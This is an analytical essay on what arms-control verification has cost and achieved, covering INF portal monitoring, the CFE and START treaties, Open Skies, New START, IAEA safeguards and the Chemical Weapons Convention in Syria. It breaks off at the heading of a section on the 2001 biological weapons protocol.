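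In 1988 the Budget Office told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that smaller forces could save as much as $1.1 billion a year. Senator Jesse Helms disputed this and asked GAO for a second opinion. GAO expected savings of $219 million in fiscal 1988 and $240 million in fiscal 1989, and about $1.2 billion on the Pershing II between April 1988 and September 1995. The two offices' estimates were closer than they appear, because the Budget Office was describing a year after the missiles had gone, while GAO's annual figures covered two years when most of them were still in place.

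Much of the expected saving was in personnel. GAO's *INF Treaty* (1989) counted 16,701 military and civilian posts attached to the missiles, most of them in the Air Force's cruise missile units. The treaty saved this money only if the armed forces shrank by as many people, since soldiers who moved to other units would still be paid. GAO's *INF Treaty* (1988) reported that the Pershing II and cruise missile programmes had cost $2.6 billion and $3.45 billion by the end of fiscal 1987. These sums overstate what the United States gave up, because the money was already spent and the Air Force later found other uses for equipment worth more than $500 million.

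On money alone, the treaty was worth its cost even with the lower estimate of savings, about $230 million a year. Less than three years of savings at that rate would pay for thirteen years of monitoring and the destruction of the missiles. The short payback period matters because Washington might well have retired the missiles in the early 1990s anyway, given that Krass considered them militarily worthless in the Europe that emerged after Gorbachev's reforms. Only the savings before then would count as a benefit of the treaty.

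### Watching the factory gates

Portal monitoring was the most expensive part of the system. The Soviet Union wanted to keep building a long-range missile, the SS-25, which looked much like the banned SS-20. It assembled the SS-25 at Votkinsk, near the Urals, in a plant that had also made the SS-20. Satellites could not reliably distinguish the two missiles when they left the plant in closed containers, so the treaty let each side station up to 30 inspectors at one of the other's factories.

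The Americans at Votkinsk patrolled a 4.7-kilometre perimeter and checked departing road vehicles and railcars around the clock, according to *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk*. They worked in pairs, with a duty officer and three inspectors on each shift. A contractor supplied another 23 people, including engineers, linguists, physician assistants and chefs. Thirty Soviet inspectors did the same job at the Hercules plant in Magna, Utah, which had made the Pershing II. Lifflander (2012) writes that they inspected every departing vehicle long enough to hold a banned missile.

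Portal monitoring cost the United States $12.4 million a year. Krass describes that as about ten times the yearly cost of base inspections, but on his own figures it is closer to sixteen, since base inspections averaged $750,000 a year. If either measure lowered the yearly chance of a serious violation by one percentage point, base inspections would be worth their cost if the violation would do more than $75 million of harm. For portal monitoring, the threshold would be $1.24 billion.

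In 1988 a reasonable official could have believed that portal monitoring was worth its cost. It closed a gap left by satellites and visits to declared bases, and nobody yet knew how far to trust Gorbachev. But a government set on keeping SS-20s could have assembled them away from the monitored factory, and it would still have needed crews, bases and exercises, any of which might have given it away. As the Soviet military threat faded, an attempt became less likely, but monitoring cost no less. By the early 1990s it probably no longer added enough security to justify the expense.

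Negotiators seem to have reached the same view. The first American draft of the next missile treaty, START, proposed portal monitoring at five sites, but the signed version provided for only one. Krass says cost played an important part in the change. Neither the treaty on conventional forces nor New START, signed in 2010, included permanent monitoring of factories. All three treaties kept base inspections.

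Krass suggested that the INF inspections had perhaps delivered most of their political benefit by 1996, and that carrying out all the remaining ones through 2001 might not be cost-effective. Stopping early would have required talks with the other parties, because each side had a right to inspect the other.

### Tanks, aircraft and troops in Europe

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), signed in November 1990, offers the clearest comparison between forecast and outcome. It set equal limits on the weapons that NATO and the members of the collapsing Warsaw Pact could keep between the Atlantic and the Urals. Each group was allowed 20,000 tanks, 30,000 armoured vehicles, 20,000 artillery pieces, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters, and had to reduce its weapons to these limits by November 1995.

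The Budget Office expected the CFE treaty to cost the United States $105–780 million in one-time expenses and $25–100 million a year. That implies at least $180 million over the first three years if the one-time costs came early, as the office thought likely. GAO's *Nations' Treaty Compliance and U.S. Cost Control* (1993) put the three-year cost at $134.4 million, part of it projected. Unlike the INF figures, this total includes salaries. Twelve agencies reported about $96 million, and GAO's auditors identified nearly $39 million more, mainly in staff costs. The Central Intelligence Agency gave them no figures, but the Budget Office's forecast was still clearly too high.

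The United States saved money by destroying very little. It gave about 2,800 tanks, armoured vehicles and guns to five NATO allies, which scrapped older equipment instead. It had to open only its bases in Europe to inspection. It had to accept 33 inspections in the first four months, equal to 20% of its declared units and sites, and 11 in the following year. NATO countries shared inspection teams. When a country scrapped tanks, inspectors usually recorded the serial numbers beforehand and came back to check the pieces, although the treaty allowed them to watch the whole process.

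The United States could have spent even less. Its policy was to use every right the treaty gave it, and GAO estimated that three results of this policy cost $6 million in the first year, or 16% of the treaty's cost in fiscal 1993. Flying inspectors on military aircraft cost $3 million more than commercial fares would have. Places on inspections led by other NATO members cost over $2 million. A contractor received an extra $1 million to destroy more than 600 old tanks in Italy two months sooner, in case someone adopted an interpretation of the treaty that contradicted the official American and NATO one and that no other party had ever advanced.

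These sums are small, but they show that officials weren't applying the marginal test. American inspectors saw 94% of the equipment that the former Warsaw Pact countries eliminated in the first year. An extra American on a Dutch or German team could add little to what the team already reported. The committee of officials who set the policy didn't normally look at budgets, so it wasn't comparing the value of another place on a team with its cost. GAO recommended giving the committee a financial monitor.

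The inspections did find problems. One country claimed to have destroyed 60 tanks but properly displayed the remains of only 39. The largest discrepancy, however, was that the successor states of the Soviet Union had together accepted responsibility for eliminating 3,469 fewer weapons than it had promised to eliminate. Armenia, Azerbaijan and Georgia, which were all fighting wars, disputed Russian figures for their shares. Sending more inspectors to scrapyards could not have resolved this discrepancy.

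The Senate Foreign Relations Committee weighed these costs against savings of $10–14 billion a year from bringing home 100,000 to 150,000 American troops. Krass warned against crediting the treaty with all of these savings, since the end of the Soviet threat would have allowed the withdrawal anyway. The link is weaker than he suggests, because most of the savings came from soldiers, whom a separate agreement covered in July 1992, while the treaty limited weapons. The Budget Office had also noted in 1990 that the treaty would partly codify Soviet reductions already under way.

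Yet the CFE Treaty would have saved the United States money even if it had only a very small effect on the timing or size of the American withdrawal. It cost about $45 million a year, less than half of 1% of the lowest estimate of savings from the withdrawal. If it brought a withdrawal worth $10 billion a year forward by a single week, it saved about $190 million, more than its first three years cost. Nobody can show that it did, but it is plausible, because the treaty gave governments a schedule and a way to see that others were keeping to it.

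### What START saved depended on Washington

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), signed in July 1991, limited each side to 6,000 long-range nuclear warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers. Each side could actually keep more than 6,000 warheads, because the treaty counted a bomber without cruise missiles as one warhead however many bombs it carried.

Estimates of START's cost fell as the treaty took shape. Krass spreads one-time expenses over fifteen years, which converts the Budget Office's 1990 forecast to $127–512 million a year and a 1992 Senate estimate to $100–200 million. The Institute for Defense Analyses put verification alone at about $51 million a year. Some of the drop came from changes to the treaty, including fewer portals and less intrusive visits to undeclared sites. START entered into force only in December 1994, so none of these figures measures actual spending.

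Krass cites a Budget Office estimate of savings that averages $9 billion a year, at least twenty times the cost. The savings depended heavily on how many new weapons the United States chose to buy. An earlier study, the Congressional Budget Office's *Budgetary and Military Effects of the Strategic Arms Reduction Talks (START) Treaty* (1990), compared three American forces that would all comply with the treaty. Buying nearly every new weapon planned, including 132 B-2 bombers and 500 small mobile missiles, and retiring older ones to stay under the ceiling would save about $3 billion a year. Buying fewer new weapons would save $8 billion a year, and buying none beyond those already under contract would save $12 billion.

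The $9 billion difference between the first and last options came from choices the treaty left open. Even the $3 billion is uncertain, because the office measured it against spending in 1990. It should be compared with what the United States would have spent in later years without a treaty, and that amount was probably falling. Both superpowers withdrew most of their short-range nuclear weapons in these years, though no treaty required it. By the time START took effect, the United States had already dismantled 41 missile silos, 15 submarines and 230 bombers. Some of that was preparation for START and some would have happened anyway, but the records don't show how much of each.

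As with the CFE Treaty, START would have to account for only a modest share of the savings to justify its cost. At the highest forecast cost, $512 million a year, it would have to be responsible for about a sixth of the smallest saving. At the lowest, the Senate's $100 million, that share falls to about 3%.

A treaty can also increase spending. Perkovich points out in *No Losers* that American presidents usually need the support of military leaders to get a treaty through the Senate, and tend to win it by funding weapons the treaty does not limit. Senator Stuart Symington complained in 1972 that the administration was using the arms talks to "sandbag the Congress into heavy additional arms expenditures". Where that happens, the extra weapons should be counted as a cost of the treaty. The published savings for START do not include any such cost, though the option of buying nearly every planned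 weapon shows how it could arise.

### Open Skies and the cost of looking at pictures

The Open Skies Treaty of March 1992 allowed its members to fly unarmed aircraft with cameras and other sensors over one another's territory. It did not limit any weapons, so its entire cost was for monitoring. Congress appropriated $93.7 million over two years, mostly to modify three aircraft, before the treaty was in force and without knowing when Russia would ratify it.

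Once the aircraft were ready, each flight would cost $100,000–150,000, and hosting a foreign one about $25,000. Using the full American quota of 42 flights a year, and receiving as many, would cost $6.3 million. The Pentagon planned on about half as many flights. Existing specialists with other work to do would have to study the photographs. The Senate Intelligence Committee reported that Pentagon officials thought this work might well cost more than the photographs were worth.

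This is the marginal test, and for the United States the officials had good reason to worry. American satellites already photographed the same places, so the flights would add little, though countries without satellites had much more to gain. Any member could also buy the pictures from any flight, and the United States could use them to accuse a violator in public without revealing what its satellites could do. Krass thought these benefits might justify flying the full quota for a few million dollars more. But they are better reasons for joining the treaty than for making the twenty-third flight of the year, unless other members wanted the pictures from it.

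### Why the forecasts ran high

The forecasters often had to estimate the cost of a treaty that did not yet exist. In 1990 the Budget Office included in its estimates several START portals that negotiators later dropped, and an aerial inspection system that might have become part of the CFE Treaty. It gave wide ranges for this reason, and actual costs tended to fall at or below the low end. Negotiators could also see the estimates, and when they removed a provision because it was expensive, the forecast that included it turned out too high.

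Inspectors also found that they could identify tanks by their factory serial numbers, without the special tags that planners had expected to attach to each one. In the first four months of the CFE Treaty, the former Warsaw Pact countries carried out only half of the inspections they were entitled to, which reduced the cost of hosting them.

These explanations do not justify discounting every estimate. Costs fell most where the inspected objects were easy to count and the inspectors were ordinary soldiers paid from another budget. Krass noted one exception, the American-Soviet agreement on destroying chemical weapons, for which the 1990 forecast seems to have been too low.

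### Inspections when relations are good

The inspections' low cost would do little to justify them if they worked only between governments that had no intention of cheating. Sidney Graybeal and Michael Krepon, whom Krass quotes, wrote in 1987 that inspections are "likely to be most useful precisely when they are least needed". The INF Treaty seems to support their view. Neither side had a military reason to cheat in the late 1980s, both wanted the treaty to succeed, and many analysts thought the inspections improved detection only slightly.

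Later events support the objection more strongly. Russia eventually broke the INF Treaty by deploying a banned missile, but inspections under that treaty had ended in 2001. In February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended its part in the data exchanges and inspections of New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces. The inspections depended on Russia's consent, which it withdrew when relations were at their worst.

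Perkovich answers that arms restraint also helps to create good relations, so it makes little sense to require good relations first. His best evidence is the INF inspections, which put American and Soviet officers in regular contact and showed that Moscow would accept a degree of openness it had refused for decades. It is hard to say how much this contributed to the end of the Cold War, which had larger causes.

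Some of what inspectors learn while relations are good remains true for some time afterwards. An analyst who knows how a missile base normally operates can learn more from a satellite photograph taken after the inspectors have left. This knowledge goes out of date, so it cannot replace inspections forever, but a visit in a friendly year may still be useful in a hostile one. A government that values inspections for this reason should want a fairly small number of them at varied sites much more than it wants inspectors permanently stationed at one gate.

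### Putting a price on New START

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Each side could check the other's compliance through up to 18 inspections a year, twice-yearly declarations and notices of weapons movements. The treaty ran for ten years from 2011 and permitted one extension of up to five years. When it expired in February 2026, the limits and the right to inspect ended, leaving the two largest nuclear arsenals without a treaty cap for the first time in decades.

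One way to value such a limit is to estimate what a country might spend without it. The Congressional Budget Office's *The Potential Costs of Expanding U.S. Strategic Nuclear Forces* (2020) estimated the cost of returning to the levels in three earlier treaties. Under the cheaper approach, the United States would put more warheads on each missile and bomber and buy new ones only where necessary. Under the more flexible approach, it would keep the current number of warheads on each and buy more missiles, submarines and bombers. All amounts are in 2020 dollars and are in addition to about $240 billion for producing the forces already planned.

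| Deployed warheads | Cheaper approach | More flexible approach |
|---|---|---|
| 1,700–2,200 | No added cost | No added cost |
| 3,000–3,500 | $0.1 billion once | $114–172 billion once, $3–8 billion a year |
| 6,000 | $88–149 billion once, $4–10 billion a year | $410–439 billion once, $24–28 billion a year |

The true costs would probably be higher, since the estimates leave out making additional warheads and building new bases.

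The limit's savings depend on how likely the United States is to expand its arsenal without it. If the end of the treaty made the more flexible expansion to 3,000 warheads ten percentage points more likely, the expected cost would be $11–17 billion, plus $0.3–0.8 billion a year. The 1992 estimate for verifying START was $760 million over fifteen years, or about $1.5 billion after roughly doubling it for inflation. The expected savings would cover that cost if the limit lowered the chance of the expansion by 1.3 percentage points. Discounting future spending narrows the margin, because most of the new weapons would not be ready before the late 2030s.

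Washington might also do nothing, at no cost, and it could even go to 2,200 warheads without giving the Pentagon more money than planned. The START savings raised the same problem of attribution, but here the spending lies in the future and nobody has yet made the choice. Russia's choice matters too. In a secret letter of January 1967, which Perkovich quotes, President Johnson warned the Soviet premier that if each side built up in response to the other, both would incur "colossal costs without substantially enhancing the security of our own peoples".

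The cheapest step in the table, and in some ways the most worrying, is loading more warheads onto existing missiles, which would let the United States roughly double its deployed warheads for about $100 million. A treaty that prevents this saves almost no money, but it may be worth a great deal to the country those missiles threaten. Americans would feel the same about a Russian force that could grow as cheaply. Avoided spending is therefore a poor guide to the value of a limit when the forbidden step is easy. Inspections also matter most in these cases, because the change would involve so little visible construction. New START's inspectors could choose a missile and check how many warheads it carried, which a satellite cannot do because it cannot see inside the nose cone.

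## Inspecting civilian industry for nuclear and chemical weapons

New START allowed each side 18 inspections a year, all of military forces. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear plants around the world, carries out more than 3,000 checks a year. Much of the material and equipment for making nuclear or chemical weapons is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses, so inspectors have to visit power stations, fuel factories and chemical plants. Many of these belong to private companies, which gain nothing directly from a visit. Under a treaty between two rivals, inspectors visit only those two countries. A worldwide treaty has to treat its nearly 200 members alike, so inspectors also visit countries that seem unlikely to cheat, such as Canada.

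The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 requires members without nuclear weapons to accept "safeguards", which are checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997, bans chemical weapons altogether. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague inspects the convention's members. Both systems start from what governments declare.

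### How inspectors account for nuclear material

Safeguards resemble an audit. A plant's operator records all the uranium and plutonium on site, the government reports the totals to the IAEA, and inspectors compare the reports with their own measurements. Where a plant handles material as powder or liquid, they calculate how much is missing over a given period:

Material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

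With perfect measurements and no losses, the result would be zero unless someone had removed material. Real measurements contain errors, so inspectors have to judge whether a gap is too large for error to explain. They compare the gap with a "significant quantity", roughly the amount that might be enough to make a bomb. This is 8 kilograms for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, an amount containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235.

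A plant that processes 800 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1% has an uncertainty of 8 kilograms, which is one significant quantity. Inspectors therefore have to visit such plants often and take many samples. A reactor is usually easier to check because its fuel comes in assemblies that inspectors can count. Seals and cameras show whether anyone has moved the assemblies between visits.

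Speed matters too, because a government could turn diverted material into a weapon before inspectors notice it is missing. In a July letter to Iran, the IAEA (2025) restated its goal of detecting the loss of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within a month. Inspectors also check that a plant matches the design its government submitted, because material could be removed through an undeclared pipe or door.

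These measures protect declared material but can't reveal an undeclared plant. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme for more than ten years while inspectors routinely approved its declared sites.

### Watching countries nobody suspected

At the end of 1994 the IAEA had 858 facilities and other locations under safeguards, on a budget of about $70 million a year. That budget had barely changed in real terms since 1984, while the number of facilities rose by about ten a year. According to Krass, inspections fell from 11,000 person-days in 1990 to about 9,500 in 1994. The share of facilities where the agency fully met its own goals fell from 83% to 68%.

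Most of the money went to countries that had large nuclear industries and did not appear to want a bomb. Germany and Japan accounted for 60% of the budget and Canada for another 10%. The agency spent another 8–10% in states that already had nuclear weapons, and much of the rest in countries such as Belgium, Sweden and Spain. Krass concluded that at least 85% of the budget paid for monitoring countries that posed virtually no threat of acquiring nuclear weapons.

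This happened because the agency treated its members equally. It could not openly call one member more suspicious than another, so it treated the risk in each country as proportional to the amount of nuclear material there. Krass thought most people would happily give up ten years of routine monitoring of Canada's fuel for one day at two waste sites in North Korea.

More money would not have got inspectors into North Korea's waste sites, because North Korea was refusing to let them in. Moving a tenth of the money spent on unsuspected countries would have raised spending on all the others by more than half, but Krass himself thought the inspections would be cheap. The agency's first samples had already suggested that North Korea's account of its plutonium was wrong. The 85% figure is therefore a better argument for spending less on routine inspections than for expecting the savings to help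 catch a cheat somewhere else.

Equal treatment also made it more expensive to improve safeguards. Developing countries traditionally insisted that richer members match any increase in the safeguards budget with more technical aid. Krass estimated that this demand effectively doubled the cost of strengthening the system.

### Whether safeguards now follow risk

The agency's work has grown faster than its budget. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025) allots €171.4 million a year to nuclear verification, or 39% of the operating budget. The $70 million of the mid-1990s would be about $150 million at today's prices, so real spending has risen by between a fifth and two-fifths, depending on the exchange rate. The number of sites has risen by about half. In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards for 190 states and carried out about 3,000 checks at more than 1,300 facilities and other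 locations.

Inspectors spent over 14,000 calendar days at these sites in 2023, according to Nuclear Engineering International. That is about 11 days per site, about the same as in 1994 if the agency counted days the same way. Governments plan to build many more reactors, but the IAEA's members refused to raise its budget even in line with inflation. This cut 3.8% a year from the agency's original proposal. Some members also pay late. The EU complained that they still owed €124.2 million, equal to nearly a third of what the agency had charged them for 2025.

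Since the 1990s the IAEA has tried to plan its inspections around each country as a whole instead of applying one formula to every plant. A country can sign an additional protocol that gives inspectors more information and wider access. If they find no sign of missing material or undeclared activity, the agency can draw a "broader conclusion" that all the country's nuclear material is in peaceful use. It can then visit declared plants less often, an arrangement it calls integrated safeguards. JAEA, Japan's atomic energy agency, counted 75 states with the broader conclusion for 2024, 71 of which were under integrated safeguards.

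In principle, this shifts inspections towards where the risk is greater. A country that has shown more of its nuclear industry gets fewer visits, and any member can qualify on the same terms, so nobody has to draw up a list of suspects. The number of countries in the scheme doesn't measure how many inspection days have actually shifted. A large plutonium plant still requires many measurements, however much other governments trust its owner. Time saved in one country is of little use if another refuses to let inspectors in.

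The agency has also begun to withhold judgment when it has too little information. For 2024 it drew no conclusion about 15 states still using an old agreement that exempts countries with little nuclear material from most checks. The IAEA said it could no longer reach one because of the limits on its verification there. Withholding judgment costs almost nothing and helps prevent false confidence, because governments can see what the agency doesn't know.

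### What chemical inspections were expected to cost

The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts chemicals into three schedules. Schedule 1 contains warfare agents and other chemicals with few peaceful uses, while Schedules 2 and 3 contain chemicals that industry uses more widely. Inspectors can also visit "other chemical production facilities", which make ordinary organic chemicals but might be able to switch to making weapons.

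Before the convention took effect, nobody knew how much an inspection would cost a plant. The Office of Technology Assessment's estimates ranged from $10,000 to $500,000, depending on the size of the plant, the type of inspection and how much it disrupted production. Krass assumed an average of $100,000 and 50 inspections a year, which would cost American industry $5 million annually. The industry was already spending nearly $5 billion a year to comply with environmental rules, so even 50 inspections at $500,000 each would have cost 0.5% of that amount.

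A small firm could still find a single visit expensive, and paperwork is harder to handle for a company with few staff. Krass mentioned government subsidies and an industry insurance fund as ways to spread the burden. Either would address the complaint that a few firms were paying for everyone's security, though inspections would be no cheaper overall.

Governments faced the larger bill. Analysts expected the OPCW to need $150–250 million a year, of which the United States would pay about a quarter, or $40–60 million. Krass added the cost of a separate agreement with Russia on destroying both countries' chemical weapons, for a total of $100–150 million a year. But when he asked whether the convention was worth ratifying, he used this total as its cost, although it was more than twice the expected American contribution to the OPCW.

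In 1990, the Congressional Budget Office noted that a convention with many members would cost more to verify than the agreement with Moscow and would save no more money. It left out the cost of destroying American chemical weapons because the United States seemed certain to destroy them anyway.

### What they cost in practice

The agreement with Russia never took effect, and the OPCW turned out much smaller than expected. For 2026, the OPCW (2025) approved a budget of €82.9 million, including €33.2 million for verification. Adjusted for inflation, the whole budget is less than a third of the lowest forecast. If the United States paid a quarter of members' contributions, as Krass assumed, its share would be about €20 million.

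One reason is that the OPCW carries out fewer inspections than Krass's figures imply. He assumed 50 a year in the United States alone. In 2025 the OPCW carried out 200 in 39 countries, according to its *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). Of these, 130 were at other chemical production facilities, 49 at Schedule 2 plants, 11 at Schedule 1 plants and 10 at Schedule 3 plants. Several thousand plants worldwide are open to inspection, so most are not inspected in a given year.

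The OPCW plans 210 industry inspections in 2026 and 241 in 2027. India objected to the lower number, arguing that the organisation could carry out 241 in both years without a larger budget. Judging by the OPCW's figures, an extra inspection appears to be cheap. The 2026 verification budget comes to about €158,000 per industry inspection, but that overstates the cost because the budget also covers checks on the destruction of old weapons. Between 2026 and 2027 the verification budget rises by about €1 million and industry inspections rise by 31, or about €31,000 for each added inspection. This is a rough estimate, since prices and other duties may also change between the two years.

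The decision whether to add one more inspection should use the €31,000 figure, because most of the other costs would remain without it. An extra inspection need not achieve much to justify that cost, but it might still fail to do so if it goes to a plant that nobody suspects in a country that has never wanted chemical weapons. Inspections also face limits other than money. In March 2026, the OPCW's director-general warned that worsening security, travel costs and restrictions in several countries might prevent the organisation from completing that year's plan.

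### Showing inspectors less

Chemical companies worried more about what inspectors might learn than about the cost of a visit. An inspector skilled enough to recognise signs of a nerve agent can probably also recognise a valuable manufacturing process. Krass noted that inspectors might take home commercial secrets, or knowledge of advanced chemical plants that could help their own countries make weapons.

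The convention deals with this partly through managed access during challenge inspections, in which one member demands a visit to a suspected site in another. The inspected country may cover equipment, put away papers, switch off computer screens or let inspectors enter only a random selection of rooms. It must then make every reasonable effort to show by other means that what it is hiding is unrelated to chemical weapons. American agencies trained plant operators to prepare for inspections.

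Engineers also tried to build the limits into the equipment. Chemists commonly identify an unknown sample with a gas chromatograph joined to a mass spectrometer. The chromatograph separates the mixture into its chemicals, and the spectrometer breaks up their molecules and weighs the fragments, which produces a pattern usually distinctive to each chemical. An ordinary instrument compares that pattern with a large library and can identify much of what a factory makes. The portable instrument planned for the convention was meant to identify banned agents and little else. Planners also considered requiring inspectors to do all the analysis on site, then destroy the data or leave it there.

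Krass found that, by the mid-1990s, most of the research money for these instruments went into such restrictions. That money protects companies but does not help detect weapons, so it shifts part of the burden from firms to taxpayers. This is reasonable, because the public benefits from the treaty and one leaked process could be worth more to a competitor than the inspection cost.

But the restrictions also increase the chance of missing something. An instrument that recognises only a list of agents will not identify any others, although the convention bans the use of any toxic chemical to kill or harm people. In February 2026, five European governments announced that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, who died in prison in 2024, had been poisoned with epibatidine. The convention's schedules do not name this toxin, which originally comes from a South American frog and which laboratories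 have been able to make since the 1990s. The case shows the weakness of searching only for listed agents, although inspecting chemical plants would probably not have prevented a poisoning that needed so little material.

Destroying the data has a similar drawback, because a second laboratory can't recheck a disputed result. That may be acceptable on a routine visit to a trusted company. When the OPCW was looking for a hidden arsenal in Syria, it sent samples to outside laboratories.

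### What inspectors could establish in Syria

Syria joined the convention in 2013, under Western pressure after a chemical attack on Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which an international operation coordinated by the OPCW then destroyed, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*. Inspectors could verify the destruction because they had a declared quantity to check it against.

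They could not establish that the declaration was complete. From 2014 onwards the OPCW reported that it could not confirm Syria's account, according to the United Nations' *Syria Chemical Weapons Concerns Widen with New Evidence*. Membership did not stop the attacks either. OPCW investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that a helicopter controlled by Syrian air force units dropped a gas cylinder on caves near Kafr Zeita in October 2016, injuring 35 people. In 2021 the members suspended Syria's voting rights, which the Associated Press's *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026) describes as the first sanction of its kind.

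Inspectors began finding the hidden weapons only after Bashar al-Assad lost power in December 2024 and a new government let them in. Syria had declared 26 sites under Assad, but information given to the OPCW suggests that more than 100 others may have been involved, according to the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria’s Chemical Weapons*. In May 2026 inspectors found undeclared munitions, including rockets of the type used at Ghouta (UN Geneva, 2026). The new government added a production plant and two storage sites to the declaration in June. In August it destroyed 42 bombs under OPCW supervision, the first verified destruction of such weapons in Syria since 2014.

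Documents and former officials provided much of the information that earlier inspections could not. In January 2026 alone, Syria handed over more than 50,000 pages. But inspections could still fail even with the government's help. Former weapons experts had told the OPCW of 75 suspicious cylinders at a base near Aleppo, but security problems delayed the visit. When inspectors arrived in January, the cylinders had been gone for a month, and officials said a local scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them. Syria's envoy to the OPCW, quoted in the Arms Control Association's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*, doubts that a completely accurate declaration will ever be possible.

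Inspectors failed to find the weapons, but they found serious gaps in Syria's declaration and kept reporting them for a decade. Any government that believed Syria had disarmed completely was ignoring the OPCW's reports. The inspections therefore gave little false confidence, which is a benefit even when nobody can find what is missing.

Syria also shows how little of the OPCW's budget goes to places suspected of cheating. The director-general calls Syria the organization's most complex and resource-intensive task, but the 2026 budget puts only about €440,000, roughly 0.5% of the total, into a special fund for it. The regular budget may also cover some of the staff involved, but members expect voluntary donations to pay for most of the search for Syria's weapons, even though the country is known to have cheated. Routine inspections of chemical companies, by contrast, have guaranteed funding.

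### The argument over ratification

The US Senate approved the convention in April 1997, after a dispute about whether inspections this limited were worth paying for. Kathleen Bailey, an opponent quoted by Krass, said the cost would not be too high for effective verification but was "excessive for marginal verification". General John Shalikashvili, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, admitted that verification would be "less than perfect" but thought the convention would make American forces less likely to face chemical weapons in regional wars. Jessica Stern, another supporter, argued that it would deter chemical warfare better than the status quo, and that few of its opponents would call the elimination of Russia's stockpile a bad bargain.

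Bailey was largely right about detection. Syria kept weapons hidden for more than ten years, and smaller quantities would be even harder to find. But weak verification can be worth buying if it is cheap enough, and she gave no reason to think the benefit was smaller than the cost. Suppose a chemical attack on American troops or civilians would do $10 billion of harm. Spending $150 million a year on verification would be worthwhile if it lowered the yearly chance of an attack by 1.5 percentage points. The price Bailey was judging turned out to be several times too high. With a contribution of around €20 million, the required reduction is closer to 0.2 points, or somewhat more after adding the costs of American officials and companies.

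Stern's first claim is too weak to answer her, because a convention can be better than nothing and still cost too much, as Krass pointed out. The destruction of Russia's stockpile is a stronger argument. Russia declared about 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons and finished destroying them in 2017 under OPCW supervision. But Moscow had already agreed in 1990 to destroy most of its chemical weapons, and Western aid helped pay for the work, so the convention was only partly responsible.

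Krass defended the convention on different grounds, arguing that once the major powers had decided to disarm, verification would add little to the bill, since destroying the American stockpile alone would cost more than $10 billion. That is true, but a small added cost can still be a waste, so it makes more sense to judge verification by its benefits. It gave Russia and the United States independent confirmation that each was destroying what it had declared, at a time when neither had much reason to take the other's word for it.

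Shalikashvili's prediction is difficult to test because nobody knows which attacks would have happened without the convention, but Syria offers some support for it. American troops began operating there in 2015, after the OPCW had overseen the removal of 1,300 tonnes of chemicals that might otherwise have been used against them or captured by the Islamic State. Military threats made Assad give up the chemicals, but the convention supplied an organisation that could check and destroy them within about a year. Shalikashvili also promised that the Pentagon would maintain strong chemical defences. This meant the treaty would not save money on those defences, but it was a sensible protection against the false confidence that critics feared.

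Stern wanted to reduce costs by holding fewer routine inspections and relying more on challenge inspections. Challenge inspections depended on governments being willing to accuse each other, and none requested one in the convention's first 25 years. She also suggested letting countries anonymously nominate plants in other countries for "routine" visits. Non-aligned and developing countries had already rejected that idea during the negotiations, and the OPCW instead chose plants through a weighted lottery that took no account of suspicion.

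### Whether inspecting everyone buys access

Krass defended all these visits to unsuspected countries mainly on political grounds. He argued that they make it more legitimate to inspect countries more likely to want forbidden weapons, and that they put pressure on smaller states to join. A government that would refuse inspectors sent by the United States may accept them from an agency that also inspects Germany and Japan.

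Inspections would not have to reduce the risk of proliferation by much to justify their cost. In the mid-1990s the IAEA spent about $42 million a year in Germany and Japan. If a new nuclear-armed state would do the world $100 billion of harm, that spending was worthwhile if it lowered the yearly chance of one emerging anywhere by about 0.04 percentage points. Some of that reduction might come from Germany and Japan themselves. Countries that nobody suspects today may be suspected in twenty years, and China and South Korea may not trust Japan as much as the United States does.

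The evidence for legitimacy is strongest on whether states join. By June 2025, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force, and the developing countries' rejection of Stern's nominations suggests that many would have resisted a system aimed openly at them. Once a country joins, inspectors can learn things that are hard to discover from outside. In North Korea, they found through the first inspections it allowed that its account of its plutonium was false.

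Legitimacy has been much less effective at preserving inspectors' access. North Korea shut inspectors out after they found a discrepancy. Syria joined the chemical convention because of military pressure, and membership did not make Assad reveal what he had hidden. In June 2025 Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear sites. By November, the IAEA (2025) had resumed inspections at many of the undamaged facilities but not at the damaged ones, and its director-general said that the status of Iran's enriched uranium urgently needed attention. The agency aims to detect a diversion within one month, and five had passed since the attacks. The legitimacy gained from decades of inspections in Canada and Japan had not secured access to this uranium, the material that mattered most.

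Equal treatment still has value in such cases because it makes a refusal harder to excuse. Iran cannot easily claim that the IAEA asks it for something no other member has to provide, and a country that breaks a common rule is easier to sanction than one that turns down a rival's demand. This benefit depends on every country facing the same rules, but the number of visits can differ. Inspecting Japan less often should do little damage to the agency's legitimacy if Iran could earn the same terms, but exempting Japan because Washington trusts it would do a great deal.

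## The biological weapons protocol that the United States rejected in 2001

The nuclear and chemical treaties require members to declare what they have and to admit inspectors to check those declarations. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, requires neither. Its members promise not to develop, produce or stockpile germs and toxins as weapons. A member that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where Moscow has always had a veto. In the 1990s the members tried to add inspections through a protocol. The United States, which had helped to start the effort, rejected the draft in July 2001.

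### What the draft required

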